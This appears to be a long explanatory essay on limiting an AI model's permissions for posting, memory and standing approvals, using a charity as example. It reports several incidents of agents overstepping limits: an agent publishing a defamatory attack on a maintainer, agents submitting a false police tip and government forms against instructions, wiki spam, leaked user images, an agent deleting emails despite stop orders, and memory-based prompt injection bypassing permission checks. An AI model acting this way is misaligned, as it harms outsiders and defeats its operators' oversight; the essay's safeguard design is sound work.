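The easiest way to place an action is to check first for features that the expected-cost rule handles badly. An action that widens the agent's powers or weakens a check on it belongs in "never delegate", though a narrow, temporary grant of access can go into "ask first". Anything that could do irreparable harm or cause outsiders a serious loss should also go into "ask first". The rule can then sort the rest. If a prompt for each action is worthwhile, the agent asks. If only a review of the whole batch is worthwhile, and mistakes can still be fixed by then, the agent acts and reports. It can do everything else freely.

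"Act and report" works only if the report arrives while someone can still correct the action. A weekly report on changes to the rota is too late if the wrong driver turned up on Tuesday. Under "ask first", someone has to be available to answer, and AWS recommends a time limit after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. The reviewer may also need to edit a request, not just approve or reject it. Bengio and colleagues point to LangChain, software for building agents, which lets a reviewer do all three with a proposed tool call. The treasurer could then correct a wrong amount without making the agent start again.

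A person decides in both of the last two tiers, but under "ask first" the agent's software holds working credentials, so a fault in the prompt or a careless click is enough to trigger the action. An agent without the credentials can't complete the action even if one of these mistakes happens.

### How published schemes compare

AWS sorts actions by impact and reversibility into three tiers called autonomous, notify and approve, which match the first three here. It has no tier for actions that an agent should never take. UT Austin has five tiers. Reading and reversible local edits run automatically, and shared drafts trigger a notification. Actions with outside consequences, such as sending email or publishing grades, need a person's approval of the exact action. Destructive actions, such as deleting data, need approval from two people, or an emergency route with stronger identity checks and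 a review afterwards.

OpenAI's guide has three levels for actions that need some form of permission. At the strictest level, the user takes over, for example for the final step of changing a password. For most consequential actions, including payments, deletions and posts, the agent asks immediately before acting. For others, such as uploading or moving files, permission in the original request is enough. The guide has no equivalent of "act and report". An earlier OpenAI agent, Operator, had a "watch mode" that fits none of the four tiers. The agent did not wait for a decision in this mode, but Bengio and colleagues report that the user had to supervise actively while it worked on sensitive sites such as email.

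The schemes differ most over particular actions. For permanent deletion, OpenAI wants one person's confirmation and UT Austin wants two people's. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* prohibits it, along with purchases, trades and creating accounts. Some of these differences probably reflect what each system is for. A browser agent can be useful without spending money, but the charity acquired its assistant partly to pay invoices. If it banned every payment, the treasurer would have to go back to entering the printer's £85 herself each month. She can still ban the assistant from changing the payment limits, and have the software hold any payment to a new account until she has rung the supplier.

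## Publishing and other public actions

A public action affects people outside the group that gave the agent its task. Examples include posts, mass emails and official filings. In the charity's week, the newsletter, the photograph of the family and the reply to the journalist are all public actions. So is the correction to the opening hours, although hardly anyone would worry about it. During 2026, agents took several public actions that no person had approved, and the five incidents below help to test which limits would have worked.

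### What sets public action apart

Deleting a post from the charity's page stops new people from reading it there, but the director can't delete screenshots that readers have already taken, and she has no list of who has them.

A mistaken post also tends to hurt someone other than the people who set up the agent. If the assistant pays the printer twice, the charity itself is short of £85 until the printer returns the money. But wrongly posting that a named borrower never returned a wheelchair harms the borrower, whose neighbours read the post and who had no say in how the charity runs its office.

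Publishing a statement also commits someone to it, which a private draft does not. Once "this chair is safe" appears on the charity's page, the charity has said it, even if nobody there knew about the post.

Borrowers may then act on that sentence, and the charity cannot see or stop their decisions. Other organisations' agents may also find the claim on the web and repeat it to someone who never saw the original.

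### Drafts, forums, replies and names

A draft carries almost none of these risks if the agent's account doesn't have permission to publish it. A written instruction not to publish isn't enough.

An internal forum is more public than a draft but less public than the open web. Its readers are colleagues, and the organisation can remove a post and often find out who saw it. But colleagues may trust the forum more than they would a stranger's website, and some have enough access to do serious damage by following bad advice.

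An agent's permission to reply in public needs tighter limits than the size of the audience suggests. A reply under a post might reach a few dozen people, while the charity's newsletter goes to 1,800. But the charity chooses what its newsletter is about, whereas anyone with an account can choose the subject of a reply by asking a question in public. A hostile person can also word the question to draw out a particular answer.

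It also matters whose name is on the account. If a post on the charity's account is wrong, readers know which organisation to complain to. An undisclosed bot misleads readers about who is writing, and if nobody knows who runs it, anyone it harms has nobody to complain to. Labelling the account as a bot corrects the false impression but doesn't identify who runs it, as an incident in February showed.

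### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is his account of what happened after an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the library's code. Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires a person who understands the change to be involved in any new code. The agent then looked up his past work and personal information and published a post that presented invented details as fact and accused him of prejudice and of protecting "his little fiefdom".

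The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he set it up to find open-source projects and submit code to them, and called this a "social experiment". He gave it a personality file that included an instruction not to back down, but little other guidance, mostly short messages such as "Respond how you want." He says he neither asked for the attack nor read it before it appeared. Shambaugh believes him, though the claim rests on the operator's word.

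Shambaugh bore the harm. He estimates that about a quarter of commenters took the agent's side. He also worries that a chatbot reviewing his job application for an employer will find the post and treat it as true. Nobody has reported such a case, but it could happen even if the post were taken down. Shambaugh asked GitHub, which hosts the code, to keep the agent's account up as a public record.

If the post had needed sign-off, the operator would have seen its 1,100 words about a named man before anyone else did. Most people would probably have refused to publish it. This operator might have approved it, given that he left the agent running for six days after the post went up and, when it relayed negative feedback to him, reportedly told it only to "act more professional". He would then at least have published the post knowingly, but that wouldn't have helped Shambaugh much because the operator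 was anonymous.

### A wrong answer on an internal forum

In March, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, according to internal messages and an incident report seen by The Information, which first reported the incident.

The advice was wrong, and it led an engineer to expose sensitive company and user data to employees not authorised to see it. The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta classed it as "Sev 1", according to the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary. Meta confirmed the incident to The Information and said that "no user data was mishandled".

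The engineer had asked for an analysis, but the agent published it. If publishing had required the engineer's sign-off, the engineer would have seen the answer first. That might not have exposed the error, since people often ask for an analysis because they don't know the answer. But the engineer could have tested the advice, or passed it on with a warning that it was untested, which would have given the colleague a reason to be careful.

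### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

In May and June, OpenAI was testing agents on web research tasks. Their web access was meant for reading but also allowed writing, and they used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026).

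According to the timeline in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the posts on DseWiki started on 24 May. A moderator noticed them on 2 June and cleaned them up. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 more edits. Stanciuc describes the activity as undetected until late August, but the moderator had been deleting the posts since June, so only OpenAI's involvement can have gone undetected until then.

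The harm was that a small site could not be used normally and a moderator lost time. OpenAI has since named this kind of posting "agent spam". *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) explains that such posts may alter information on other people's sites and leave those people to clean up.

Thirteen thousand edits in a week is more than one a minute, day and night, so no person could have approved each one. But the research required no edits, so anyone asked to approve the first would have had good reason to refuse it. Software that blocked editing would also have prevented the edits without human review.

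According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. The company argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. No US law required it to disclose this one. The EU's AI Act gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most serious ones. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when.

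### Users' images on hosting sites

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The agents were working in OpenAI's research environment and sent training and evaluation data to outside services they were using. The disclosure is in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page OpenAI updates as it reviews its agents' past activity. (Hugging Face is an online library of AI software that OpenAI's agents broke into in July.)

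The users had agreed to let OpenAI train its models on their data, but they hadn't agreed to publication, which OpenAI called "not an appropriate use of this data" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). The links were unlisted, so strangers were less likely to come across the images, and OpenAI had run the data through a privacy filter beforehand. When the news agency AFP asked whether the images showed identifiable people, OpenAI didn't say (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error*), so nobody outside the company can judge how serious the harm was. The hosting sites have helped to remove most of the images.

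A sign-off would have helped here only if the request had been clear. "Upload a file to an image host" reads like a technical step, and a busy reviewer could easily have approved it. To refuse, she would have needed to know that the file was a stranger's picture and that uploading it would put it outside the company's control.

### A false murder tip and a government form

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, groups these actions into four categories. One is Claude "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have".

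The best-known example dates from 18 July. The company had given Claude Haiku 4.5 the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in and submitted the form, leaving the name and contact fields empty. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which claimed that the writer had seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

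Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The model therefore broke none of the listed rules. Anthropic thinks it was probably producing sample text and not trying to mislead anyone, but the police would not be able to tell a sample tip from a deliberately false one.

The tip did little damage. Police found it marked as spam in the website's records, and it was never forwarded for investigation, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A better-written tip might have sent detectives after an innocent man. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and told the police in the second week of October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

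The same report described a model that submitted a government form when it should have stopped just before submission. Anthropic didn't name the agency, but the New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had filled out visa applications on the State Department's website, according to Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) says that the agents submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August, after practice versions of the site had failed to load. A later article, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), adds that the agents had explicit instructions not to submit. Anthropic says that all the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact".

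Anyone reading the Philadelphia murder tip before it went out would have stopped it, because no one had seen anything. With the State Department visa forms, somebody had identified the right place to stop and written it down, but nothing prevented the agent from going further. A more careful list of forbidden actions would have helped in the first case but not in the second, where the agents needed a block in the software.

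After its review, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour reliably.

### Whether every post needs a sign-off

If a person has to approve everything an agent publishes, the agent saves little time on short posts, because they take nearly as long to check as to write. If the director needs five minutes to write an event notice and three to check the assistant's version against the calendar, the assistant saves her less than two minutes once she has also opened the request, and she might as well write the notice herself.

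Waiting for approval can hurt outsiders too. Suppose the heating fails in the church hall on a Friday night and the charity has to call off Saturday's wheelchair repair morning. If the cancellation notice has to wait until the director wakes up and approves it, some people with limited mobility will already have set off for a locked building.

The 2026 incidents are also poor evidence about ordinary office posts. The wiki edits, the images and the forms all came from companies' own research and testing, where agents worked in large numbers or on unusual tasks. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It doesn't count the posts that went well, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

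These are good reasons not to require sign-off for every post, but they don't justify leaving the assistant unrestricted. The agents in the five incidents didn't need the freedom they had. The wiki agents didn't need to write anything, and the Meta agent only had to report back to one engineer. An organisation can often remove unneeded freedom in advance without making the agent less useful.

### Narrower permissions

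The simplest limit is a fixed list of venues. For example, the software might let the agent post only to the charity's events page. If enforced outside the model, such a list would have stopped the wiki edits, the image uploads, the police tip and the visa forms. It would also have stopped the Meta post if the forum wasn't on the list. The limit is easy to check because a program can compare an address with a list without understanding the text. It wouldn't have protected Shambaugh, because the agent attacked him on its own blog, which its operator knew about and regularly asked about ("Any blog updates?").

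Templates limit what the assistant can write as well as where it can publish. The director writes the fixed text once, and the assistant fills in blanks such as the date and the room. An assistant limited to a template for event notices could not have published 1,100 words about a maintainer's insecurity. It can still fill in the blanks incorrectly, so the software should check them against a source the assistant can't change, such as a read-only calendar. A box for "further details" would let the assistant write anything, though whoever designs the template will be tempted to add one.

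A ban on claims about named people targets the Shambaugh case, but it is hard to enforce and leaves gaps. It would not cover the police tip, which named nobody, or a post about "the family with the new ramp on Mill Lane", whom everyone in the street would recognise. It would also block harmless notices that give a speaker's name. The ban works better as a trigger for referring to the director any post that seems to be about a real person than as a guarantee that all other posts are safe.

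Delayed release holds a post for an hour or two so that a person can cancel it. This is weaker than sign-off because the post goes out unless somebody looks at it and cancels it. A delay would have done little about MJ Rathbun, whose operator left it running for six days after the attack was public. It might have worked well on the wiki, where a queue of several thousand edits would have been hard to miss.

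A label saying that an AI wrote the text would have helped most in Philadelphia. The police objected that the model had presented invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide", and a label would have removed that impression. Disclosure did not help Shambaugh, since MJ Rathbun was already writing openly as an AI when it accused him of discriminating against AI agents. A label tells readers to check the post, but it should also name the organisation so that they know who is responsible. A charity that publishes a falsehood is still responsible for it, even if the post is labelled "written by AI".

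Finally, the organisation can accept a duty to correct whatever the agent gets wrong. Someone must first find the mistake, and the false murder tip went unnoticed for 72 days. Mistakes are also hard to correct if the organisation can't trace what the agent did. In a survey by the security company Salt Security, which Cross reports, only 12.5% of organisations could consistently follow an agent's activity from the first instruction to the final output. The organisation also needs to know whom to tell. OpenAI says that it can't link the 53 images back to user accounts, which protects users' privacy but presumably also prevents OpenAI from telling them what happened. Corrections work best when the publisher knows who its readers are. If the newsletter gives a wrong date, the charity can write to the same 1,800 people, but it has no such list for a social media post.

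None of the six measures works well alone. Rules on venues and templates come first because ordinary software can enforce them before anything is published. The label and the duty to correct only reduce the harm from a bad post after people have seen it.

### An event notice and a journalist's question

For event notices, the charity can combine these limits instead of requiring sign-off. The director writes a template with blanks for the event, place, date and times, followed by the charity's phone number and a disclosure that its AI assistant posted the notice. The assistant can use the template only on the events page and the charity's social account. The software checks every entry against the calendar and allows one notice and one change per event, so that a fault can't fill the page with posts. It holds new notices for two hours before posting them. Cancellations go out at once, since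 a late one is worse than a mistaken one that somebody corrects within the hour. The volunteer who runs the event checks the page the same day and fixes any errors.

The worst likely outcome is a wrong calendar entry that sends people to the hall on the wrong day. That is a real nuisance for someone who finds travel difficult, but the director could easily have missed the error too. Anything that doesn't fit the template, such as a photograph from last year's event, goes to her for approval. The assistant also needs her approval to email the same notice to the whole mailing list, because the charity can't take an email back.

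Almost all of these limits would fail if the assistant answered the journalist's question about the faulty wheelchair with "We inspected the chair and found no fault" when nobody had inspected it. The reply would appear on the charity's own page, which is an approved venue, and it names no one. A two-hour delay would help only if the director were available to check the reply in that time. The label would tell borrowers that an AI wrote it, but some would still believe it, and a correction the next morning would be too late for someone whose brake failed overnight.

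Only a template that makes no claim about the chair helps. The director could write it before anyone asks: "Thank you for your question. We have passed it to our director. If you are worried about equipment you have borrowed from us, please stop using it and ring this number." The assistant would give this answer to every public question except a few harmless ones, such as when the charity is open, which would get other fixed replies. It may still misjudge which kind of question it has received, but at worst a journalist who asks about an injury would be sent the opening hours, which would be embarrassing but would not put anyone in a dangerous chair.

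A full answer to the journalist has to wait for the director and for the technician who can block any statement about the chair's condition. Meanwhile, the assistant can find the loan record and past inspection dates and put them in a private draft. It shouldn't promise the journalist a reply by five o'clock unless the director has agreed to it, because the promise would be public and she would have to keep it.

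## Memory that shapes later actions

In the charity's week, the assistant saved a note: "The director is happy for small invoices to go straight out." Saving it moved no money and sent nothing outside the office, but the software may put that note into the prompt for months. If a £180 invoice arrives in June, the assistant may pay it because of a sentence it wrote in March. Writing to memory is an action with a delayed effect, so the charity should judge each note by what it could lead the assistant to do later.

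A note has no effect until the assistant acts on it, so the charity need only check the assistant's actions wherever software enforces the check. If the treasurer must approve every payment to a new account, a bad note alone cannot cause one to be sent. But most of the assistant's actions go ahead without a person's approval, and a bad note can cause harm through those actions without anyone noticing.

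Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, measured how often this happens. They gave an agent lessons that several memory systems had drawn from its earlier runs, then examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A model acting as judge traced 184 of the failures (52%) to a stored lesson that the agent had followed, and found no link to memory in the rest. Memory still helped overall, so removing it would be a poor solution. With the best system, which Lee and colleagues built themselves, the average score rose from 79.5 to 90.2.

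AI systems often save memories without anyone's approval. Dash and Wu (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them unprompted. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates, and contrasts it with OpenAI's assurance to users that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Dash and Wu judged 84% of the memories in their study to be directly grounded in what the user had written.

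### What an agent stores

The assistant's memory can hold five kinds of content, and each tends to go wrong in its own way.

| Kind | Example | Who usually writes it | When it enters the prompt | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | "The hall has a side ramp" | The agent, from emails and files | When a search finds it relevant | The world changes |
| Inferred preference | "The treasurer likes short emails" | The agent, from people's behaviour | With the user's profile, or by search | It loses the situation it came from |
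| Standing instruction | "Nothing to donors before the trustees meet" | The user | Every session if it is in an instruction file | A summary drops it if it was only in the conversation |
| Learned procedure | "How to book the courier" | The agent, after finishing a task | When a similar task comes up | It loses the conditions under which it worked |
| Role or character file | "You are the charity's office assistant" | The developer or user, sometimes the agent | Every session | Small edits add up |

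A good note is useless if the software's search misses it, and an irrelevant note can distract the model if the search returns it. Many systems also merge and shorten notes from time to time, a step called consolidation. This keeps the store small, but Zhou and colleagues warn in their review that notes that are too abstract lose details needed for the current decision. They also recommend keeping notes about particular users separate from general knowledge, because the two need different rules on privacy and retention.

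### False and outdated notes

An error can remain in an assistant's memory after someone deletes the note that introduced it. Suppose the assistant wrongly records that the courier doesn't collect on Fridays. It stops booking Fridays, and two months later it looks through its past bookings and saves a new note, "Deliveries run Monday to Thursday." If a volunteer then deletes the first note, the second one remains, and the booking history seems to support it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls this error reproduction.

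*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a test on AgentDriver, an agent for driving tasks. After the experimenters put errors into its starting memory, the agent's performance fell rapidly within 500 runs, even though they added no further records.

Lee and colleagues linked each lesson to the full record of the task it came from, so that the agent could check the lesson against it. According to one stored rule, a household task was finished once an object lay beside a lit lamp, but the record behind the rule contradicted this. With access to the records, the agent failed 4.5% of the tasks it normally solved without memory, compared with 6.5% with the lessons alone. The gain is modest, and chance plays a large part in such failures, since the agent failed 9.7% of the same tasks when rerun with no memory.

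An agent's notes can be correct when written and later become outdated. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on tasks in which the right method changed partway through. After the change, a system that kept every old note succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for a system with no memory. A system that withdrew a note once new evidence contradicted it succeeded 95.0% of the time. The tests used scripted programs instead of language models, and the software could easily tell when two notes conflicted, so gains for an office agent are unlikely to be as large.

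In ordinary life, new information often makes a memory outdated without directly contradicting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. An assistant should stop suggesting bike routes, though the user never wrote "I no longer cycle." Across 400 such scenarios, the best system tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often found the new information but still accepted a question that assumed the old situation. Newer models may do better. The charity would face the same problem if the assistant had noted that a volunteer drives the van on Thursdays, and she then asked to swap a shift because of an eye operation.

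### Outside claims that turn into the user's decisions

A supplier's email says, "As agreed, you pay us on receipt," and the assistant saves the note "The charity pays this supplier on receipt." The director never agreed to that, but the note looks just like a record of her decision.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories. In each pair, the user made a claim in one history, while in the other the same claim came only from a source with no right to settle the matter, such as an outside document. They used seven memory-writing methods, each with seven models, to turn the histories into notes. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some of the outside claims became notes that implied the user's authority. The remaining combination saved none of the outside claims. On average, 17.8% of the outside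 claims became notes that implied the user's authority.

In a second test, Zhan and colleagues gave agents notes with the source already removed, and the agents took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases on average. The researchers also tested the whole path from conversation to action. In that test, labelling each stored note to show whose authority was behind it cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, and success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%.

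An attacker can exploit an agent's memory through prompt injection. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a web agent that read one manipulated product page, saved instructions from it and later recalled them on other websites, where they got past permission checks. By then the agent was no longer viewing the page, so a reviewer would have had trouble tracing the later action to its source.

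### Private details in the wrong place

While arranging a delivery, the assistant notes that a borrower hasn't been able to manage stairs since his stroke. The note helps the driver. But if the assistant recalls it a month later while writing to the volunteers about a social event, twenty people may learn about the stroke.

Dash and Wu found personal data, as European data protection law defines it, in 28% of the ChatGPT memories they studied, and psychological insights about the user in 52%. Deleting all of it would make the agent less useful, so *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) instead filters which recalled notes can enter the prompt for each task. In development tests, the filters cut leaks from one area of life into another by up to 29.5 percentage points compared with inserting every recalled note unchanged. On an outside benchmark that also covered other memory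 failures, the two versions of the filter reduced failures by only 6.7 and 8.8 points. Liu and Ding regard keeping the benefits of memory as an unsolved problem.

### Restrictions that disappear in long sessions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Screenshots that Willison (2026) describes show her sending four messages in three minutes, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent carried on. She had to run to the computer hosting the agent to stop it.

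Fortune (2026) reports that Yue had used the same set-up for weeks in a small test inbox, where she said it worked well. She said her real inbox was so large that the software had to summarise the conversation, a step called compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes this explanation to her. It describes an attempt to delete emails, whereas Fortune reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, so the extent of the loss is unclear. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages, because an earlier summary can't have removed them.

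Later experiments make her explanation plausible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled a test on the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They told an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions but not to act, let the conversation grow until it triggered compaction, and then sent a message such as "continue". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the restriction. When they repeated the restriction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

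In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran a broader test with seven models and nine tasks. Each task set a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later included a request that would break it. No model broke a rule while it was still in the prompt, but after one compaction they broke one in 30% of runs. Chen used very short summaries, and longer ones lost fewer rules. Violations of rules specific to the organisation rose by 50 points, compared with 6 for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing secret keys. The charity's rule about donors and trustees is specific to the organisation, so it is among those more at risk.

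A user may be unable to tell from the finished work that an agent's summary has dropped a rule. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Yet for the two models that could take in the most text, summarizing more often barely changed the scores. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

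### The Rathbun agent's personality file

A file that defines an agent's role is added to the prompt in every session, so one edit can affect everything the agent does afterwards. MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, had such a file, named SOUL.md. The version released by the agent's operator, which The Shamblog reprints, described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the headings "Have strong opinions", "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Its only firm rule was not to be offensive or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". It did not tell the agent to attack anyone, and it contained none of the usual tricks for bypassing a model's safety training.

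Nobody has established who wrote those lines. The file ended with an invitation for the agent to update it "as you learn who you are", and it also included a request to tell the user about any change. The operator says he doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote several lines and the agent edited or added others. Some lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, while others resemble AI writing. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction at 75%, but he gives no separate odds on who wrote the file. The operator, who is anonymous, could also have altered the file before releasing it.

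A log of every change, kept where the agent couldn't edit it, would have settled the question. Asking the agent to report its own edits was a weak substitute, because that request was in a file the agent could edit.

### Which notes need sign-off

Sign-off on a note means that the software keeps the proposed text out of every later prompt until a named person approves it. The charity should require sign-off for notes that set goals, grant permissions, define the assistant's identity or make claims about people.

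| Proposed note | Sign-off? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Loan agreements go in folders by surname" | No | Anyone can see a mistake and fix it |
| "The courier's form needs a space in the postcode" | No | The next booking will test it |
| "My main aim is to grow the mailing list" | Yes | It changes what the assistant works towards |
| "Small invoices can go straight out" | Yes | It grants a permission |
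| "I can speak for the charity" | Yes | It changes the assistant's role |
| "Mr Hughes can't be trusted with equipment" | Yes | It could count against him, and he will never see it |

Once the director approves a permission, she should enter it in the software's settings herself rather than leave it in the assistant's notes. She should specify an amount and a list of suppliers, because the assistant could take a word like "small" to mean £200 when she meant £50. Ordinary details about people, such as addresses, don't need sign-off if the assistant looks them up in the loan records each time instead of copying them into its notes.

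Requiring approval for every note would bury the director in trivia. The expected-cost rule can help here, but it needs one more quantity, because a wrong note can cause the same loss again and again. If the agent will use the note n times before anyone corrects it, asking is worthwhile when

p × n × L × d > c.

Suppose a note about delivery times has a 5% chance of being wrong, and each use of a wrong note wastes £2 of a volunteer's time. Asking a reviewer to check the note costs £1, and the reviewer would catch half the errors. If the note is used once, the check saves 5p on average, which is less than it costs. If the note is used 60 times, the check saves £3 on average. This assumes that nobody notices the error earlier, though in an office somebody often would.

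Lee and colleagues traced 184 failures to memory, but only 70 involved a wrong lesson. In the other 114, the agent applied a valid lesson to the wrong task, misused it or overlooked a better one. Someone approving those lessons in advance would have had little reason to object, so reviewing an agent's notes can't replace checking what it does.

Software can also screen notes. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes scoring each candidate note on qualities such as reliability and redundancy before storing it. That could keep out clutter, but a high score wouldn't mean the director had agreed to anything.

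### Labels, expiry dates, digests and enforced limits

Source labels have the best supporting evidence, from Zhan and colleagues' test. The software should attach the label when the information arrives, because an attacker can write "approved by the director" into an email. Shah and Kathrotia warn that if a model assigns the label later, an attacker can target that model too. A label also doesn't establish that a claim is true or applies to the current task.

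Expiry dates suit preferences and temporary arrangements. If the note about the Thursday driver lapses after three months, the assistant has to check again, although the date wouldn't help if her eye operation came in the second week. A prohibition shouldn't expire automatically. If "don't contact this family" lapsed, the assistant would be free to contact them without anyone having decided that it should.

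A digest is a regular list of new and changed notes. The director could read a month's worth in ten minutes and delete anything odd. A digest would suit notes that don't need sign-off, provided each entry shows where the note came from. But a bad note can affect the agent's actions for weeks before the digest arrives, and deleting it won't remove later notes based on it unless the software has recorded which ones they are.

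The first improvement is to keep summarization from altering restrictions. In Chen's tests, rules didn't decay when they were placed in the system message, which many frameworks leave intact during compaction. Putting the rule back after each compaction also reduced violations to zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues preserved over 90% of restrictions by keeping them in a separate list.

A preserved rule is only text, and an agent can still break it, as happened in the 13 sessions in which an agent deleted emails straight after a reminder. Shah and Kathrotia cite research on instruction files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software. They recommend keeping active approvals in a store that the agent can't modify. In Yue's case, access that let the agent read and label emails but not delete them would have protected the inbox whatever the summary left out.

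### "Prefers quick replies to the press"

In March, the local paper asks the charity for the date of its next repair morning. The director answers two days later, too late for the listings page, and writes to the assistant, "We need to be quicker with the paper." The assistant saves the note "The director prefers quick replies to the press."

In June, the journalist who asked about the faulty wheelchair follows up by email. In the comments under the charity's posts, the assistant can give her only the fixed reply, but it answers routine emails freely. It finds the note, looks up the loan record and replies within four minutes that the chair passed its inspection in January. Neither the director nor the technician has seen the reply. The statement is true, but the journalist prints it as the charity's assurance that the chair was safe.

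The note left out the listings page, so it didn't show that the director had only one kind of question in mind. A source label wouldn't have prevented what happened, because the note really did come from her. A six-month expiry date would have been too late. She might have spotted the note in April's digest, or she might have passed over it, since she likes quick replies. A request for sign-off could have failed for the same reason.

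The assistant should have proposed a narrower memory: "For event listings, the director wants to answer the local paper the same day. Source: her email of 12 March." The director can approve that entry in a few seconds, and it has little bearing on a question about an injury.

The charity also needs to close the gap in its email rules. The assistant can keep sending strangers the fixed reply about opening hours, but the software should hold every other email to anyone who isn't a borrower, supplier or volunteer. The assistant can still give the director and the technician a draft reply and the inspection record within minutes of the journalist's email, and the reply goes out once they have both agreed to it.

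## Permission given in advance

When the charity tells its software to hold every email to a stranger, it makes a standing rule, because it decides about all those emails in advance.

Preferences and habits are easy to mistake for rules of this kind. A preference is what someone would generally like. The treasurer likes to see payments before they go out, but that doesn't determine what should happen to any particular payment. "Pay the printer up to £100 a month without asking me" is a commitment, because it settles future cases. A habit is what someone keeps doing. If the treasurer has clicked "allow" on every payment since March, the log doesn't show whether she checked each one or stopped reading them at some point.

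According to Anthropic, choosing "don't ask again" at a Claude Code prompt about a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) saves a permanent rule for that project. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. Someone who only wants to dismiss a prompt in the middle of a job may therefore also be approving commands that the agent runs a year later.

### The case for deciding early

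The argument for advance rules is that people decide better before they are under pressure. If the treasurer sets a rule on a quiet morning, she isn't tempted to say yes just to finish a task. She has to think about the question only once, and she knows her own wishes better than the agent does. Her rule will already apply when a forged invoice marked "urgent" arrives late on a Friday.

Each part of this is true only sometimes. She can be calm and still not know which cases will come up, so she may sensibly refuse to commit herself.

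Deciding in advance saves effort only if the rule keeps fitting or the user can easily change it. Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. It criticises designs that treat one decision as valid in all future circumstances. The five commercial agents the researchers tried were generally better at letting users change permissions, but in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way to withdraw access to a folder except by using the operating system's controls or uninstalling the program.

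A product may also apply a different rule from the one the user chose. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking them. A draft does little harm, but when they asked why it had done this, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request.

### Yan's simulated day

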